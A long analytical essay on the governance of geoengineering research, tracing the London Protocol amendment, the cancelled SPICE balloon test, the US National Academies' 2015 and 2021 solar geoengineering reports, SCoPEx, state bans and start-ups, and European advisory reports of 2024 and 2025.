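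In October 2013 the protocol's parties went further by adopting an amendment that would make the restriction on ocean fertilisation binding and let them add other marine techniques later. Their resolution, London Protocol (2013), repeated the biodiversity convention's conclusion that no single approach yet met basic criteria for "effectiveness, safety and affordability". Those are three of the Society's four criteria, though an assessor could easily choose them independently.

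The amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties to enter into force. PortNews (2013) reported that there were 43 parties, so 29 would have had to accept it. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency that administers the treaties, listed nine acceptances, including Britain's in 2016. According to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, the amendment was still not in force, and IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025) records that officials reminded countries that year that more acceptances were needed. Until the amendment enters into force, the 2008 and 2010 resolutions apply, which set out what governments should do but are not legally binding. Neither treaty regulates aircraft spraying sulphur into the stratosphere.

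### The SPICE balloon

Britain did not create the £10-million-a-year programme. As with nanotechnology, public dialogue was easier to get: in 2010 the Natural Environment Research Council held workshops with about 90 people in Birmingham, Cardiff and Cornwall. Research money came through a "sandpit", a workshop where scientists devise projects together and compete for funds. It funded two projects, one comparing geoengineering methods and the other called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* put the cost of SPICE at £1.6 million. The project was to last about three years, and its whole budget was less than a sixth of what the Society had wanted Britain to spend each year. A larger British programme of outdoor research came only in 2025, through the government's Advanced Research and Invention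 Agency.

Matthew Watson of Bristol University led SPICE, with engineers and scientists from several universities and the company Marshall Aerospace. The team wanted to know which particles other than sulphate might reflect sunlight well, what a large release would do to the climate, and how to get the particles into the stratosphere. Its idea was to pump the material from the ground through a pipe held up by a balloon at a height of about 20 kilometres.

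Only the delivery work required an outdoor test. The engineers planned to fly a tethered helium balloon at one kilometre and pump water up a hose at 100 kilograms an hour. The water would emerge as mist and evaporate before reaching the ground. They mainly wanted to see how the wind moved the balloon and its tether. The test was a very small step towards the full system, because a column of water one kilometre high presses on its base with almost a hundred times atmospheric pressure, and a 20-kilometre column with almost two thousand times. Nobody involved thought the test would harm the environment or affect the climate.

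But when the researchers announced the test in September 2011, they called it "the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK". More than 50 organisations signed an open letter demanding that it stop. Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice* reports that environmental groups also told the climate minister, Chris Huhne, that the test broke an international decision against large-scale tests. Spraying a little water is hardly a large-scale test, though it is arguable whether a balloon in the open air counts as "a controlled setting".

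The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which provided most of the money, had foreseen trouble and required the project to pass a checkpoint, called a stage gate, before the balloon could fly. According to slides on the National Academies website, the panel overseeing the stage gate consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from a civil society group. The panel did not let the test go ahead, because the team had not done enough to communicate with the public or discuss the possible impacts.

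Public opinion was less hostile than the open letter suggested. Pidgeon and colleagues (2013) discussed the test with members of the public and found almost all willing to let it proceed, although very few were comfortable with using stratospheric aerosols. Participants in such a study hear balanced information and have time to think. They can also accept an experiment without accepting its purpose, a distinction the campaigners rejected.

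In May 2012 the team cancelled the flight, and those involved gave different reasons. Watson cited the lack of international agreement on governing such research. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the SPICE team, blamed the research council: "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". In a statement that the Science Media Centre circulated, another scientist said that the uncleared stage gate was reason enough to postpone the flight. There was also a patent application on some of the technology. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reported that the applicants were Hunt, another Cambridge engineer and a consultant, Peter Davidson. The application was awkward because the Oxford Principles treated geoengineering as a public good, and it gave critics reason to suspect a commercial motive. But the test was already stuck at the stage gate, so the application probably hastened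 the cancellation more than it caused it. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

Stilgoe argues that the test exposed the flaw in the Society's threshold. The balloon would have been allowed under any limit based on physical effect, but people objected to the experiment's purpose and to where it might lead, and measuring its cooling effect cannot settle those objections. One SPICE scientist told him that drawing a bright line around harmless experiments "undermines everything that SPICE is trying to figure out", because the team was meant to consider the distant consequences of its work. Stilgoe would instead involve the public in deciding what experiments are for, but this gives scientists no way of knowing beforehand which ones may proceed. He suggests that even computer simulations might deserve public oversight, and it is hard to see what research would then be exempt.

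### Respectability and ignorance

Critics feared that an academy's attention would make geoengineering respectable. Stilgoe argues that researchers, including himself and other social scientists, came to treat a speculative idea as something that already existed and only needed to be assessed and regulated. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate scientist, thought the whole idea "crazy" and considered field experiments a dangerous step towards using it. The Society's publicity gave such critics some grounds for concern. The Royal Society's press release, *Stop emitting CO2 or geoengineering could be our only hope* (2009), argued for cutting emissions, but a reader who saw only the headline would see geoengineering presented as a possible fallback.

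The working group replied that ignorance was more dangerous. It wrote that without good advice, governments might dismiss useful techniques while enthusiasts promoted dangerous ones. Shepherd said the world might fail to cut emissions, so research on the side effects and governance of a Plan B had to start "now" if one was to be available.

Crutzen's paper, the first parliamentary inquiry and the companies interested in fertilising the sea all came before the report, so people would have discussed geoengineering even if the Society had said nothing. The report had more effect on how they discussed it. MPs and ministers used its two classes, as did the US academies, which gave each class its own volume in 2015. Stilgoe and Pidgeon, who disagreed with parts of the approach or tested it on the public, both used the Society's definition. Specialists had separated the two classes before, but the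 report made the distinction common. This also helped opponents, who could now attack solar geoengineering without attacking tree planting.

It is impossible to tell whether the report weakened efforts to cut emissions. Governments failed to agree on the cuts it recommended, but they had been failing to agree on cuts for years, which is why the group wrote the report.

The cancelled balloon test complicates both positions. Keith, who favoured research, called the test "misguided" because it aimed to make delivery cheaper, and he saw cost as the one problem solar geoengineering did not have. Stilgoe, a critic, valued SPICE for treating cost and feasibility as open questions, because the belief that solar geoengineering is cheap and easy made it seem inevitable. Campaigners against the technology had helped stop an experiment that might have begun to show whether it was as easy as its supporters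 assumed.

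## The US academies' solar geoengineering reports of 2015 and 2021

The Royal Society had studied geoengineering on its own initiative, but the US academies had government sponsors. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NASA, the Department of Energy, the US intelligence community and the National Academy of Sciences paid for their first study. The sponsors asked for a technical evaluation of a few proposed methods and for general comments on the consequences of using them, including for national security. A committee led by geophysicist Marcia McNutt published two volumes in February 2015, one on carbon dioxide removal and one on reflecting sunlight.

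### Why there were two volumes

The National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015) prefers the term "climate intervention" to "geoengineering" because the committee thought "engineering" suggested a more precise and controllable process than any of the proposals offered. The report calls solar geoengineering "albedo modification" (albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects).

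The committee said it became apparent during the work that the two approaches differed vastly. The table shows the main contrasts it drew.

| | Carbon dioxide removal | Reflecting sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of warming | Reduces it | Leaves it in place |
| New global risks | None | Yes |
| Cost compared with cutting emissions | Similar or higher | Low |
| Speed | Modest effects within decades | Large effects within years |
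| Who could do it | Major emitters, acting together | One country, acting alone |
| If it stops abruptly | Limited consequences | Significant consequences |
| What will decide its use | Mostly cost | Mostly risk |

The contrast is a little too simple. The committee left ocean iron fertilisation out of the removal column to focus on the proposals that raised the fewest problems, and it warned that any given statement might not hold for every method. Still, the last row shows a real political difference, because a government can cover a cost with a subsidy but can't use one to remove a risk that nobody has measured.

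The committee recommended investment in carbon dioxide removal to make it cheaper and more reliable. It opposed using albedo modification "at this time" on a scale large enough to alter the climate, because nobody could quantify the risks and existing satellites could not track what the particles did. It called sustained albedo modification without emission cuts or carbon removal "irrational and irresponsible".

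The committee nevertheless wanted research, and described three situations in which governments would need the results. Climate change might become intolerable, with crops failing throughout the tropics. Countries might agree to phase in a small amount of cooling as a trial. Or someone might start cooling the planet without permission, and others would have to detect it and work out its effects. The committee accepted that research might distract from cutting emissions, but judged that the dangers of climate change now outweighed that risk, provided the research was well designed and governed.

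Most of this research was to be "multiple-benefit", meaning work on clouds, aerosols and the Earth's energy balance that climate scientists needed anyway. Agencies could pay for it without announcing a geoengineering programme. But the academies' next committee complained that federal spending on the subject was hard to identify because nobody had defined what counted as geoengineering research.

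The 2015 committee also asked for satellite instruments that could measure the balance of incoming and outgoing energy to better than 1 watt per square metre, which might reveal a secret programme strong enough to offset a quarter of the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide. It was much vaguer about rules for research. It said that choosing a governance structure was outside its task and recommended "a serious deliberative process" to decide which experiments needed extra oversight. It didn't say who should run the process or set a deadline or budget, which made it easy for everyone to leave the job to someone else.

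### The 2021 research plan

The next committee was asked to fill those gaps. NOAA, NASA and the Department of Energy paid again, joined by four private foundations and an academy fund. Chris Field, a Stanford climate scientist, chaired the 16-member committee. According to *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance* (Parson, Corbett and colleagues, 2021), only one member came from outside North America. Several had published research on solar geoengineering.

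The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) proposed spending $100–200 million on solar geoengineering research over five years, plus about 20% more for governance and public engagement. The research spending would have averaged $20–40 million a year, about 1% of federal spending on global change research. This would still have been a large increase, since all funders in North America together had spent about $26 million on the subject between 2008 and 2018, more than two thirds of it from private donors.

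The committee wanted the programme to start small and to leave about a quarter of the money unassigned, so that managers could respond to what they learned. Half of the rest would go to physical effects and technical questions, and half to public attitudes, ethics, international conflict and the purposes of the research itself. The committee thought leaving out any of these topics would weaken the programme. Lowry (2021), in *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research*, reported Field as saying that the research might show that solar geoengineering deserved more effort or that governments should drop it.

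### Limits on outdoor experiments

The Royal Society had left undefined the size below which an experiment would need no special rules. The American committee proposed numbers as an upper limit on the size of experiments, and those below the limit would still need a permit, an impact assessment and public engagement. Researchers could release material only to obtain critical observations that laboratories, computer models and accidental experiments such as volcanic eruptions and ship exhaust could not provide.

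One limit allowed a single experiment to release up to 1,000 kilograms of a fairly inert, low-toxicity substance, and all experiments worldwide up to 10,000 kilograms a year. By comparison, an aircraft in trouble may dump 53,000 kilograms of fuel. SPICE, the cancelled British balloon test, would have had to spray mist for ten hours to reach the single-experiment limit.

The other limit was on temperature. Each experiment could cause at most 100 billionths of a degree of cooling, averaged over the whole planet and over 100 years. The National Academies committee used this average so that it could compare sea salt, which stays in the air for days, with stratospheric particles, which last a year or more. The limit equals a hundred-thousandth of a degree for one year, a hundred times less than instruments can detect. The committee assumed no more than ten experiments a year, so their combined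 effect would still be about ten times too small to detect. Under this limit, researchers could, for example, raise the reflectivity of 2,500 square kilometres of cloud by about 15 percentage points for six hours.

A regulator can weigh the material before a flight, but compliance with the temperature limit would have to be calculated, because the change would be too small to detect. Some of those calculations would involve the same cloud processes that the experiment was meant to clarify. This was tolerable because the committee set the limit so low that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and the effect would still be undetectable. The low limit did not settle the objection that stopped SPICE, which was about where experiments lead. The committee called for a separate assessment of social and political effects before each experiment.

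### The registry, the review panel and the exit ramps

The National Academies committee proposed a public registry of who was doing what research, modeled on the registration of clinical trials. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to consider a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and Congress later made registration compulsory for many trials. Scientists complied because they needed to publish. Funders and journals could apply the same pressure to solar geoengineering without waiting for a law. American law already requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it, but it doesn't require a permit, and it doesn't cover computer models or laboratory work.

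Funders would also require the researchers they support to follow a code of conduct. Under the code, according to *Reflecting Sunlight*, a slide presentation by committee member Frumhoff, researchers would publish their funding sources, limit conflicts of interest, avoid experiments with detectable effects on the climate and refuse money from funders who did not put emission cuts first. The committee also asked researchers to pledge not to enforce patents against others in the field.

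These tools work on people who depend on grants and journals, but a company that raises money from investors and sells a product needs neither. The committee recognized part of this problem and warned that firms with a usable technology would have a financial interest in seeing governments use it. It did not recommend banning commercial research, because aircraft and nozzle manufacturers might do some of the work best. The permits it proposed would bind everyone, but legislators would first have to create them.

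The committee proposed that the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across 13 federal agencies, run the programme. A panel of experts and stakeholders, including foreign advisers and people from vulnerable communities, would regularly review the results and decide whether more research was justified. The committee also described a standing advisory body that would meet in public and recommend policy. It admitted that the coordinating office could not control agencies' budgets, a weakness the academies had already found in the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

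The review panel would need an "exit ramp", the committee's term for criteria and procedures for ending a project, a line of research or the entire programme. According to the National Academies, grounds for ending research would include unacceptable physical, social or geopolitical risks and clear evidence that a technique would not work. The committee was equally worried that research would continue out of habit, because agencies tend to renew projects every year to meet researchers' expectations and avoid an argument.

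The committee suggested three ways to break the habit. A project could have a fixed term and milestones that it must meet to continue. The funder could warn researchers that money would end in a year unless they reached certain goals. Or the funder could be required to cancel some projects every year, which would force it to rank them. Each method would need a reviewer who oversees several kinds of research, since someone who oversees only one has little reason to close it. The committee did not say how much risk was unacceptable, and critics could doubt whether a panel would ever close a field that employed many of the experts it consulted.

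### What Congress and the White House did

Ted Parson, a law professor at UCLA, thought the 2021 report was arguably the most important contribution to the debate since the Royal Society's report. He called it the first clear, specific recommendation for a solar geoengineering research programme from such a body. The 2015 committee had also recommended a programme but had not said how large it should be or who should govern it. Parson's colleague Charles Corbett pointed out that the 2021 report was only a proposal and that Congress would have to act.

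In December 2019, 15 months before the 2021 report, Congress gave NOAA $4 million to study the stratosphere and the Earth's energy balance, and a year later $9 million. Funding stayed near that level in the next few budgets, which was less than half the lowest annual average the committee proposed. The funding therefore did not result from the 2021 report. It fits the 2015 advice better, because NOAA used much of it for balloon and aircraft measurements of stratospheric particles. Those measurements would help to detect another country's programme as well as serve ordinary climate science. SilverLining, a non-profit group that campaigns for such research, had also pressed for the funding.

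In a 2022 spending law, Congress told the White House science office to prepare a five-year research plan for solar geoengineering. The office published one in June 2023, along with an initial framework for governing the research. The document covered many of the same topics as the academies' reports, including transparency, international cooperation and the need to compare the risks of solar geoengineering with those of unchecked warming. But the White House announced at the same time that it did not plan to set up a comprehensive research programme.

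### SCoPEx

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, tested the academies' approach to governance more directly, although its organisers had started before the academies set out that approach. The chemist Frank Keutsch led it, and David Keith, who had served on the Royal Society's working group, helped to devise it. A balloon with propellers was to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust, a five-hundredth of the weight the academies would have allowed, about 20 kilometres up. It would then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved.

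Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019, before any flight, to review the science, safety and public engagement. The team planned a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021 to test equipment without releasing anything. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter demanding that the project stop. They complained that nobody had consulted them and that the technology carried catastrophic risks. E&E News' *National Academies urge U.S. to study artificial cooling* covered the dispute alongside the academies' report, and noted that the researchers had repeatedly stressed how small and safe the project was.

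On 31 March 2021, six days after the academies published their report, the advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked with people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, had already withdrawn. The team never flew the balloon, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

Governance arguably worked, because an independent body delayed a test that lacked local consent. But the advisory committee had spent nearly two years on the project before the Saami Council's letter, and a flight with no release posed little physical risk that needed review. The opponents mostly objected to the purpose of the research, so better consultation might have produced a clearer refusal instead of a flight. An exit ramp is supposed to end research because of what somebody has learned, but SCoPEx ended before it had taken a measurement in the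 stratosphere.

A University of Washington team had a similar experience after less preparation. In April 2024 it began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how they might brighten clouds. City officials complained that they had not known about the work and stopped it the next month. Consultants for the city found no significant health risk, but in June the city council refused to let the experiment resume.

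### State bans and start-ups

Tennessee passed the first state ban in 2024. The law prohibits anyone from intentionally releasing substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight. Legislators wrote in the bill's preamble that the federal government might carry out such experiments over the state, and some spoke as if the spraying had already begun. That idea is a version of the "chemtrails" theory, which holds that the condensation trails behind aircraft are chemicals the government is secretly spraying. Other supporters distrusted the idea of altering the sky.

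Florida followed in June 2025 with a law that makes such releases a felony, with fines of up to $100,000, and requires airports to report aircraft that carry the equipment. The law replaced the state's licensing system for weather modification with a ban, whereas the academies had wanted to add permits where the law had none. Louisiana also passed a ban that year, and legislators in many other states proposed bans.

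These laws have little effect on the danger that worried the academies. Particles released in the stratosphere spread around the globe, so Tennessee can't protect its sky by stopping launches from its own soil. But a state can stop small, open local experiments of the kind the 2021 committee hoped to make possible.

Make Sunsets, a start-up founded in 2022, meanwhile went ahead without the academies' rules. It releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. After it revealed launches in Mexico, the Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. Each balloon carries a couple of kilograms at most, far below the academies' weight limit. But the company would fail their other tests, because it is not trying to answer a research question that modelling cannot answer, and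 no independent body reviews its flights.

Stardust, an American-Israeli company founded in 2023, has more serious engineers and far more money. In October 2025 it raised $60 million from investors, more than twice what all North American funders had spent on solar geoengineering between 2008 and 2018. It was developing its own reflective particle, had sought patents and hoped to sell a complete system to governments. The 2021 committee had wanted open data, patent pledges and no work aimed solely at deployment until governments had decided whether to deploy. Stardust's business depended on going against these recommendations, although its founders said governments should make the decision.

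### Federal policy since 2025

The Trump administration took up the critics' suspicions and weakened the Global Change Research Program, which the academies had chosen to run the research. In April 2025 it cancelled the contract that supplied most of the program's staff. The same month the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets about its launches. In July the agency published web pages on contrails and geoengineering, stating that the government was not conducting outdoor tests. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress from Georgia, introduced a bill to make weather modification a federal crime.

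Private donors have taken over some of the organising. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy arranged a three-day summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, attended by more than 250 people from six continents. The non-profit's chief scientist, Joshua Elliott, described President Trump's re-election as "a nail in the coffin" of existing climate policy. The 2021 committee had wanted philanthropy to complement federal money, because private donors do not answer to the public as federal funders do, and had wanted as much as possible to happen in the open.

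### Did separating carbon removal help it?

Public funding for carbon dioxide removal, by contrast, grew. The academies published a detailed research agenda for it in 2018, and in 2020 Congress authorised a federal research programme. The infrastructure law of 2021 provided $3.5 billion for four regional centres to capture carbon dioxide from the air, more than 17 times the largest sum the academies recommended for solar geoengineering research. In 2022 Congress raised a tax credit to as much as $180 for each tonne a company captures from the air and stores underground. The Trump administration put the grants for the centres under review in 2025, but Congress kept the credit.

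The separate volumes plausibly helped. A senator could support carbon removal without having to defend putting sulphur in the stratosphere, and officials could treat it as one more energy technology. But other causes were stronger. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 set temperature goals, and in 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that every route it studied to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot relied on some removal. The tax credit dated from 2008, and Congress first extended it to air capture early in 2018, before the academies published their agenda. Oil companies and oil-producing states also stood to gain, because they had the wells, pipelines and engineers to store the gas.

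Separating solar geoengineering from carbon dioxide removal may have hurt it, because it was easier to attack on its own and no industry or region had jobs that depended on it. The 2015 committee was right to stress its risks, but doing so did not help the research get funded.

### Rules that the main parties did not want

The 2021 plan assumed that governments could study solar geoengineering without moving towards using it. Many opponents reject this assumption. Parson and colleagues reported that critics tend to equate research with deployment, and argued that nobody had shown a plausible way for small studies to force governments to continue. Parson thought regular break points could prevent this kind of lock-in. He also argued that blocking research would not stop a desperate government from using solar geoengineering later, since a dozen or so countries could probably already deploy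 it badly.

The critics had a better argument about who was making the decisions. Some scholars objected that the committee had called for an inclusive, international process and then laid out an American programme in detail before that process began. Even a supporter, Adrien Abecassis, expected that a $100 million programme would make other countries less reluctant and that many would see it as serving American interests. The committee listed the risk that a programme would make the technology seem legitimate or create a community with a stake in using it. It also wrote that research could not resolve differences in values.

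Exit ramps, the provisions for ending research, can reassure people who fear its momentum toward deployment, but only if those people trust the panel that would use them. They do not reassure a legislator who believes that the spraying has already begun, and an investor in a reflective particle does not want them. The federal government, the only body that could have built the programme, declined to take responsibility for the subject more than it objected to the academies' reasoning.

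The devices have had more success among scientists and campaign groups. In 2022 a group of atmospheric scientists, several of them from federal laboratories, proposed six checkpoints for cloud-brightening research, each with an exit ramp. The American Geophysical Union published an ethical framework in 2024, and Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) expressed the hope that broad participation in the framework would add weight to earlier calls for a code of conduct. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, argued that the field was much less ungoverned than people often say, although most of the activity was in the Global North. These efforts share the academies' vocabulary, but codes and principles for the field existed before 2021, so the committee was partly passing on what specialists already thought.

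The closest thing to the academies' scheme is now a private research governance platform, developed by the non-profit Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG) with the Geophysical Union, an Indian research institute and an American environmental group. DSG's *Engineering our Planet* (2026) describes the platform's two main parts as a research registry and a charter covering conflicts of interest and public engagement. Both are voluntary, so academic scientists who want public trust have a reason to join, but a company with a secret particle can stay out, as most manufacturers did when British and American regulators asked them to volunteer information about nanomaterials.

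## European advice on solar geoengineering in 2024 and 2025

Between December 2024 and November 2025, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers, the Royal Society and the French Academy of Sciences all published reports on solar geoengineering. They relied on largely the same climate modelling but differed in their advice. The Commission's advisers recommended a moratorium on use with an exemption for small experiments. The French Academy called for a ban and opposed research on the methods, while the Royal Society took no position on a ban or on research.

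### The Commission's question

Frans Timmermans, then the Commission's vice-president for climate policy, sent the request in August 2023. He asked how the EU should address the risks and opportunities of researching and possibly using solar geoengineering, and which governance systems might suit techniques of different kinds and scales.

According to the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Scoping paper* (2023), the Commission already considered use of solar geoengineering at its current stage "an unacceptable risk for humans and the environment", and national governments shared its scepticism. The Commission still lacked a detailed position for international talks and a plan for research funding, and it wanted advice on both within about a year. The advice therefore had a ready use, which the 2004 nanotechnology report had lacked. But advice against using the technology would only repeat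 the Commission's existing view, so a later EU policy against it would be weak evidence of the advisers' influence.

### Twenty experts who disagreed

The EU splits scientific advice into two stages. SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), a consortium of about 120 academies from 40 countries, reviews the evidence. Seven chief scientific advisers, rather than the academies, then decide what to recommend.

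The physicist Johannes Quaas and the energy policy scholar Benjamin Sovacool chaired SAPEA's working group of 20, which met ten times in eight months. It included Simone Tilmes, who models stratospheric aerosols, and Aarti Gupta, a political scientist who had co-written a 2022 proposal for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. In the preface to SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), the chairs acknowledged that some members did research that others thought should be prohibited.

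The group chose to report its disagreements over how well models represent the real conditions in which governments would act, and over whether anyone could govern a global programme fairly for decades or longer. Several members doubted that research, even with field trials, could do much to reduce the uncertainty about such a programme. The group also found no established method for comparing all the risks of solar geoengineering with all the risks of climate change without it.

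SAPEA therefore offered a list of options, some of which contradicted each other. The EU could make research a funding priority or refuse to fund any. It could prohibit use on its territory and review the prohibition every four or five years. Some members warned that a restrictive policy would leave the United States dominating the research and make it more likely that one country would act alone. Others replied that prohibitions have often been used in international law to prevent countries from acting alone. SAPEA could leave these disputes to the chief advisers, whereas an American consensus committee would have had to settle them or narrow its recommendations until everyone could sign.

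### A moratorium with an exemption

The chief advisers published their opinion on 9 December 2024. SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a set of webinar slides, lists their five recommendations. They put emission cuts first, then proposed an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering to offset warming. They also asked the EU to negotiate a global governance system under which nobody would use it for the foreseeable future. They thought the risks were too uncertain for its use to be compatible with the precautionary principle or the EU's commitment to "do no harm". They recommended that the EU review the evidence every five to ten years.

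They treated research differently, and wanted public funding for it as long as the money did not come out of research on cutting emissions or adapting to climate change. They also wanted ethical requirements for both public and private projects. A moratorium would cover large outdoor experiments. The global treaty would exempt some limited outdoor research, subject to permits that took social, cultural and environmental effects into account.

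The boundary between large and small experiments was again hard to draw. According to SRM360's *The European Commission Receives Recommendations on SRM*, the advisers defined a large experiment as one that risks significant effects across borders and harm beyond the site. This is close to the Royal Society's 2009 boundary and has no numerical limit like the 1,000 kilograms the US academies proposed in 2021, so a permit officer would have to judge each case. But under these rules the officer could also consider objections that have little to do with physical harm, like those that stopped the SPICE balloon.

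Europe gave up little in the short run with a moratorium on use, because nobody was ready to start. In one published plan, about 100 aircraft would each make 4,000 flights a year, carrying 25 tonnes per flight, to deliver 10 million tonnes of material annually. These aircraft do not exist, and they would have to reach about 25 kilometres, seven kilometres higher than Concorde. The advisers quoted estimates of $18–107 billion a year to offset 0.5 to 1 degree of warming. The Royal Society's 2009 comparison of methods had used a figure of less than $1 billion a year for more cooling. If the newer estimates are right, fewer countries could afford to act alone than people once feared.

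The EU's ethics advisers, whom the Commission's president appoints, published a separate opinion on the same day, *Solar Radiation Modification* (Biller-Andorno, Patrão Neves and colleagues, 2024). They called large outdoor experiments "a slippery slope to actual deployment", especially those using stratospheric aerosols. They also wanted the public, including people in poorer regions, to take part in any decision, and suggested appointing commissioners to represent future generations.

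The exemption for small experiments did not satisfy campaigners. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Civil society groups decry recommendations to EU on Solar Radiation Modification* reported that Indigenous and climate justice groups thought the advice risked legitimizing the technology.

### The British briefing and the French ban

Keith Shine, a meteorologist at Reading, chaired the group that wrote the Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025). The Society concluded that a globally coordinated programme could lower the average temperature and reduce many effects of warming, including sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. But the programme could make some regional changes worse, and nobody can reliably say where.

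The Society used "globally coordinated" to mean a programme in both hemispheres, guided by science and backed by wide international agreement, with a commitment to continue for decades or even centuries. It also described a modelling study of what might happen without such coordination, in which 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide were released each year in the northern hemisphere alone. That amount is the low end of the range the EU advisers gave for a programme to cool the whole planet. In the model, the northern edge of the tropical rain belt moved about 500 kilometres south, and plant growth fell by 60–100% in parts of Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Senegal, Chad and Sudan.

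Scientists might need decades to detect the effect of solar geoengineering on surface temperature with confidence, because natural variation is large, particularly within regions. Monitoring would therefore not quickly settle who was to blame for a bad harvest. If a programme stopped, the warming it had masked would return within one or two decades.

The Society wrote that solar geoengineering combined with other climate policies could carry fewer risks than climate change without it, though the comparison was hard to quantify. It said solar geoengineering should "at best" supplement emission cuts, and that anyone thinking of using it would first need a thorough international assessment covering ethics, engineering and cost as well as climate science. *UK science academy sees promise in solar geoengineering* (Harvey, 2025), an E&E News article, noted that the Society made no concrete policy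 recommendations. The Society did not repeat its 2009 opposition to a moratorium on experiments or its 2009 request for public research money.

In October 2025, the French Academy of Sciences published a report whose title called for caution and strict regulation. Erbach (2026) writes in *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the academy recommended a ban on the use of solar geoengineering. It also opposed research specifically on these methods, because such research might normalise the idea and discourage emission cuts.

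| | Commission's chief advisers | Royal Society | French Academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Moratorium, with regular reviews | Sets out conditions, no recommendation | Ban |
| Large outdoor tests | Moratorium | No recommendation | Opposed |
| Small outdoor tests | Allowed with a permit | No recommendation | Opposed |
| Modelling and laboratory work on the methods | Public funding | No recommendation | Opposed |

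### Why they disagreed

Much of the difference between the advice from the European Commission's advisers and the Royal Society comes from the questions they were answering. The Commission needed a negotiating position, so its advisers had to say what the EU should support and oppose. The Royal Society set out to summarise climate science, which it could do without telling ministers what to do.

They also applied different tests. The Society mostly compared a warmer world with the same world under solar geoengineering, and on that basis expected fewer wildfires and no significant fall in global crop production. The chief advisers asked whether anyone understood the technology well enough to use it, and it fails that test even if the model results are encouraging. SAPEA's members had argued over this point, because the favourable results assume that governments will cooperate for a very long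 time.

The procedure seems to have mattered more than the membership. A group that included both Tilmes and Gupta was very unlikely to agree on one policy, but the EU did not ask it to. The seven advisers who chose among the options did not have to negotiate with either camp.

The French Academy differed from the others on whether research itself does harm. There is little evidence that it does. Erbach cites an experiment in which information about solar geoengineering did not change the behaviour or climate policy preferences of almost 2,300 participants. But the experiment, like the Royal Society's focus groups in 2009, involved members of the public, not oil companies or finance ministers.

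These positions suggest that scientists are more likely to accept a moratorium if it lets research continue. The chief advisers recommended one on a use that nobody was ready for, with a date for review and most research allowed to continue. The ban that the British academies wanted in 2004 on cleaning soil with nanoparticles was similar, since it would have lasted until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. In 2009 the Royal Society rejected a moratorium on geoengineering because it would have stopped experiments. An academy is likely to accept a halt to research only if it believes, as the French Academy did, that the research is part of the danger. The sample is small, and the chief advisers are not an academy. The French Academy is the only academy in the table that recommended a ban.

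### What the EU did

The European Parliament was the first to act, calling for an EU-wide moratorium on the use of solar geoengineering in an October 2025 resolution on that year's UN climate conference. According to Erbach, it also urged the Commission to "proactively negotiate" a global framework based on non-deployment, to improve the EU's ability to detect undeclared use, and to ensure that public money for this research did not replace funding for other climate research. The chief advisers had made all three of these recommendations, the one on negotiation in almost the same words. This overlap is better evidence of their influence than the call for a moratorium, which campaigners had also demanded.

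In January 2026 the climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, acknowledged, in answer to a parliamentary question, the risks of developing the technology without clear international governance. National governments went further in April, when the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU Energy and Climate Diplomacy* (2026) called for a moratorium on use and for close monitoring of geoengineering initiatives.

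Council conclusions state a political position and are not law. Ministers justified theirs by citing decisions under the biodiversity and marine dumping treaties, and did not mention the advisers. The EU had supported the 2010 biodiversity decision, and the parties to that treaty reaffirmed it in November 2024, a month before the advisers reported. Ministers also had a new reason to act, since Stardust had raised its $60 million the previous autumn. In its reaction, *From moratorium to mandate*, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations cited that investment as a sign that a market was forming. The advisers probably helped to turn old scepticism into a specific policy, but ministers left out the exemption for small experiments and the regular reviews. They said only that the EU would keep discussing governance, including the governance of research.

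### Britain pays for experiments

Britain was meanwhile funding research of the kind the French Academy opposed. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, announced 21 projects under a £56.8 million programme called Exploring Climate Cooling. Before adjusting for inflation, that is more than half of the £100 million over ten years that the Royal Society asked for in 2009. The Society published its new briefing months after the announcement, so the briefing cannot have prompted the programme.

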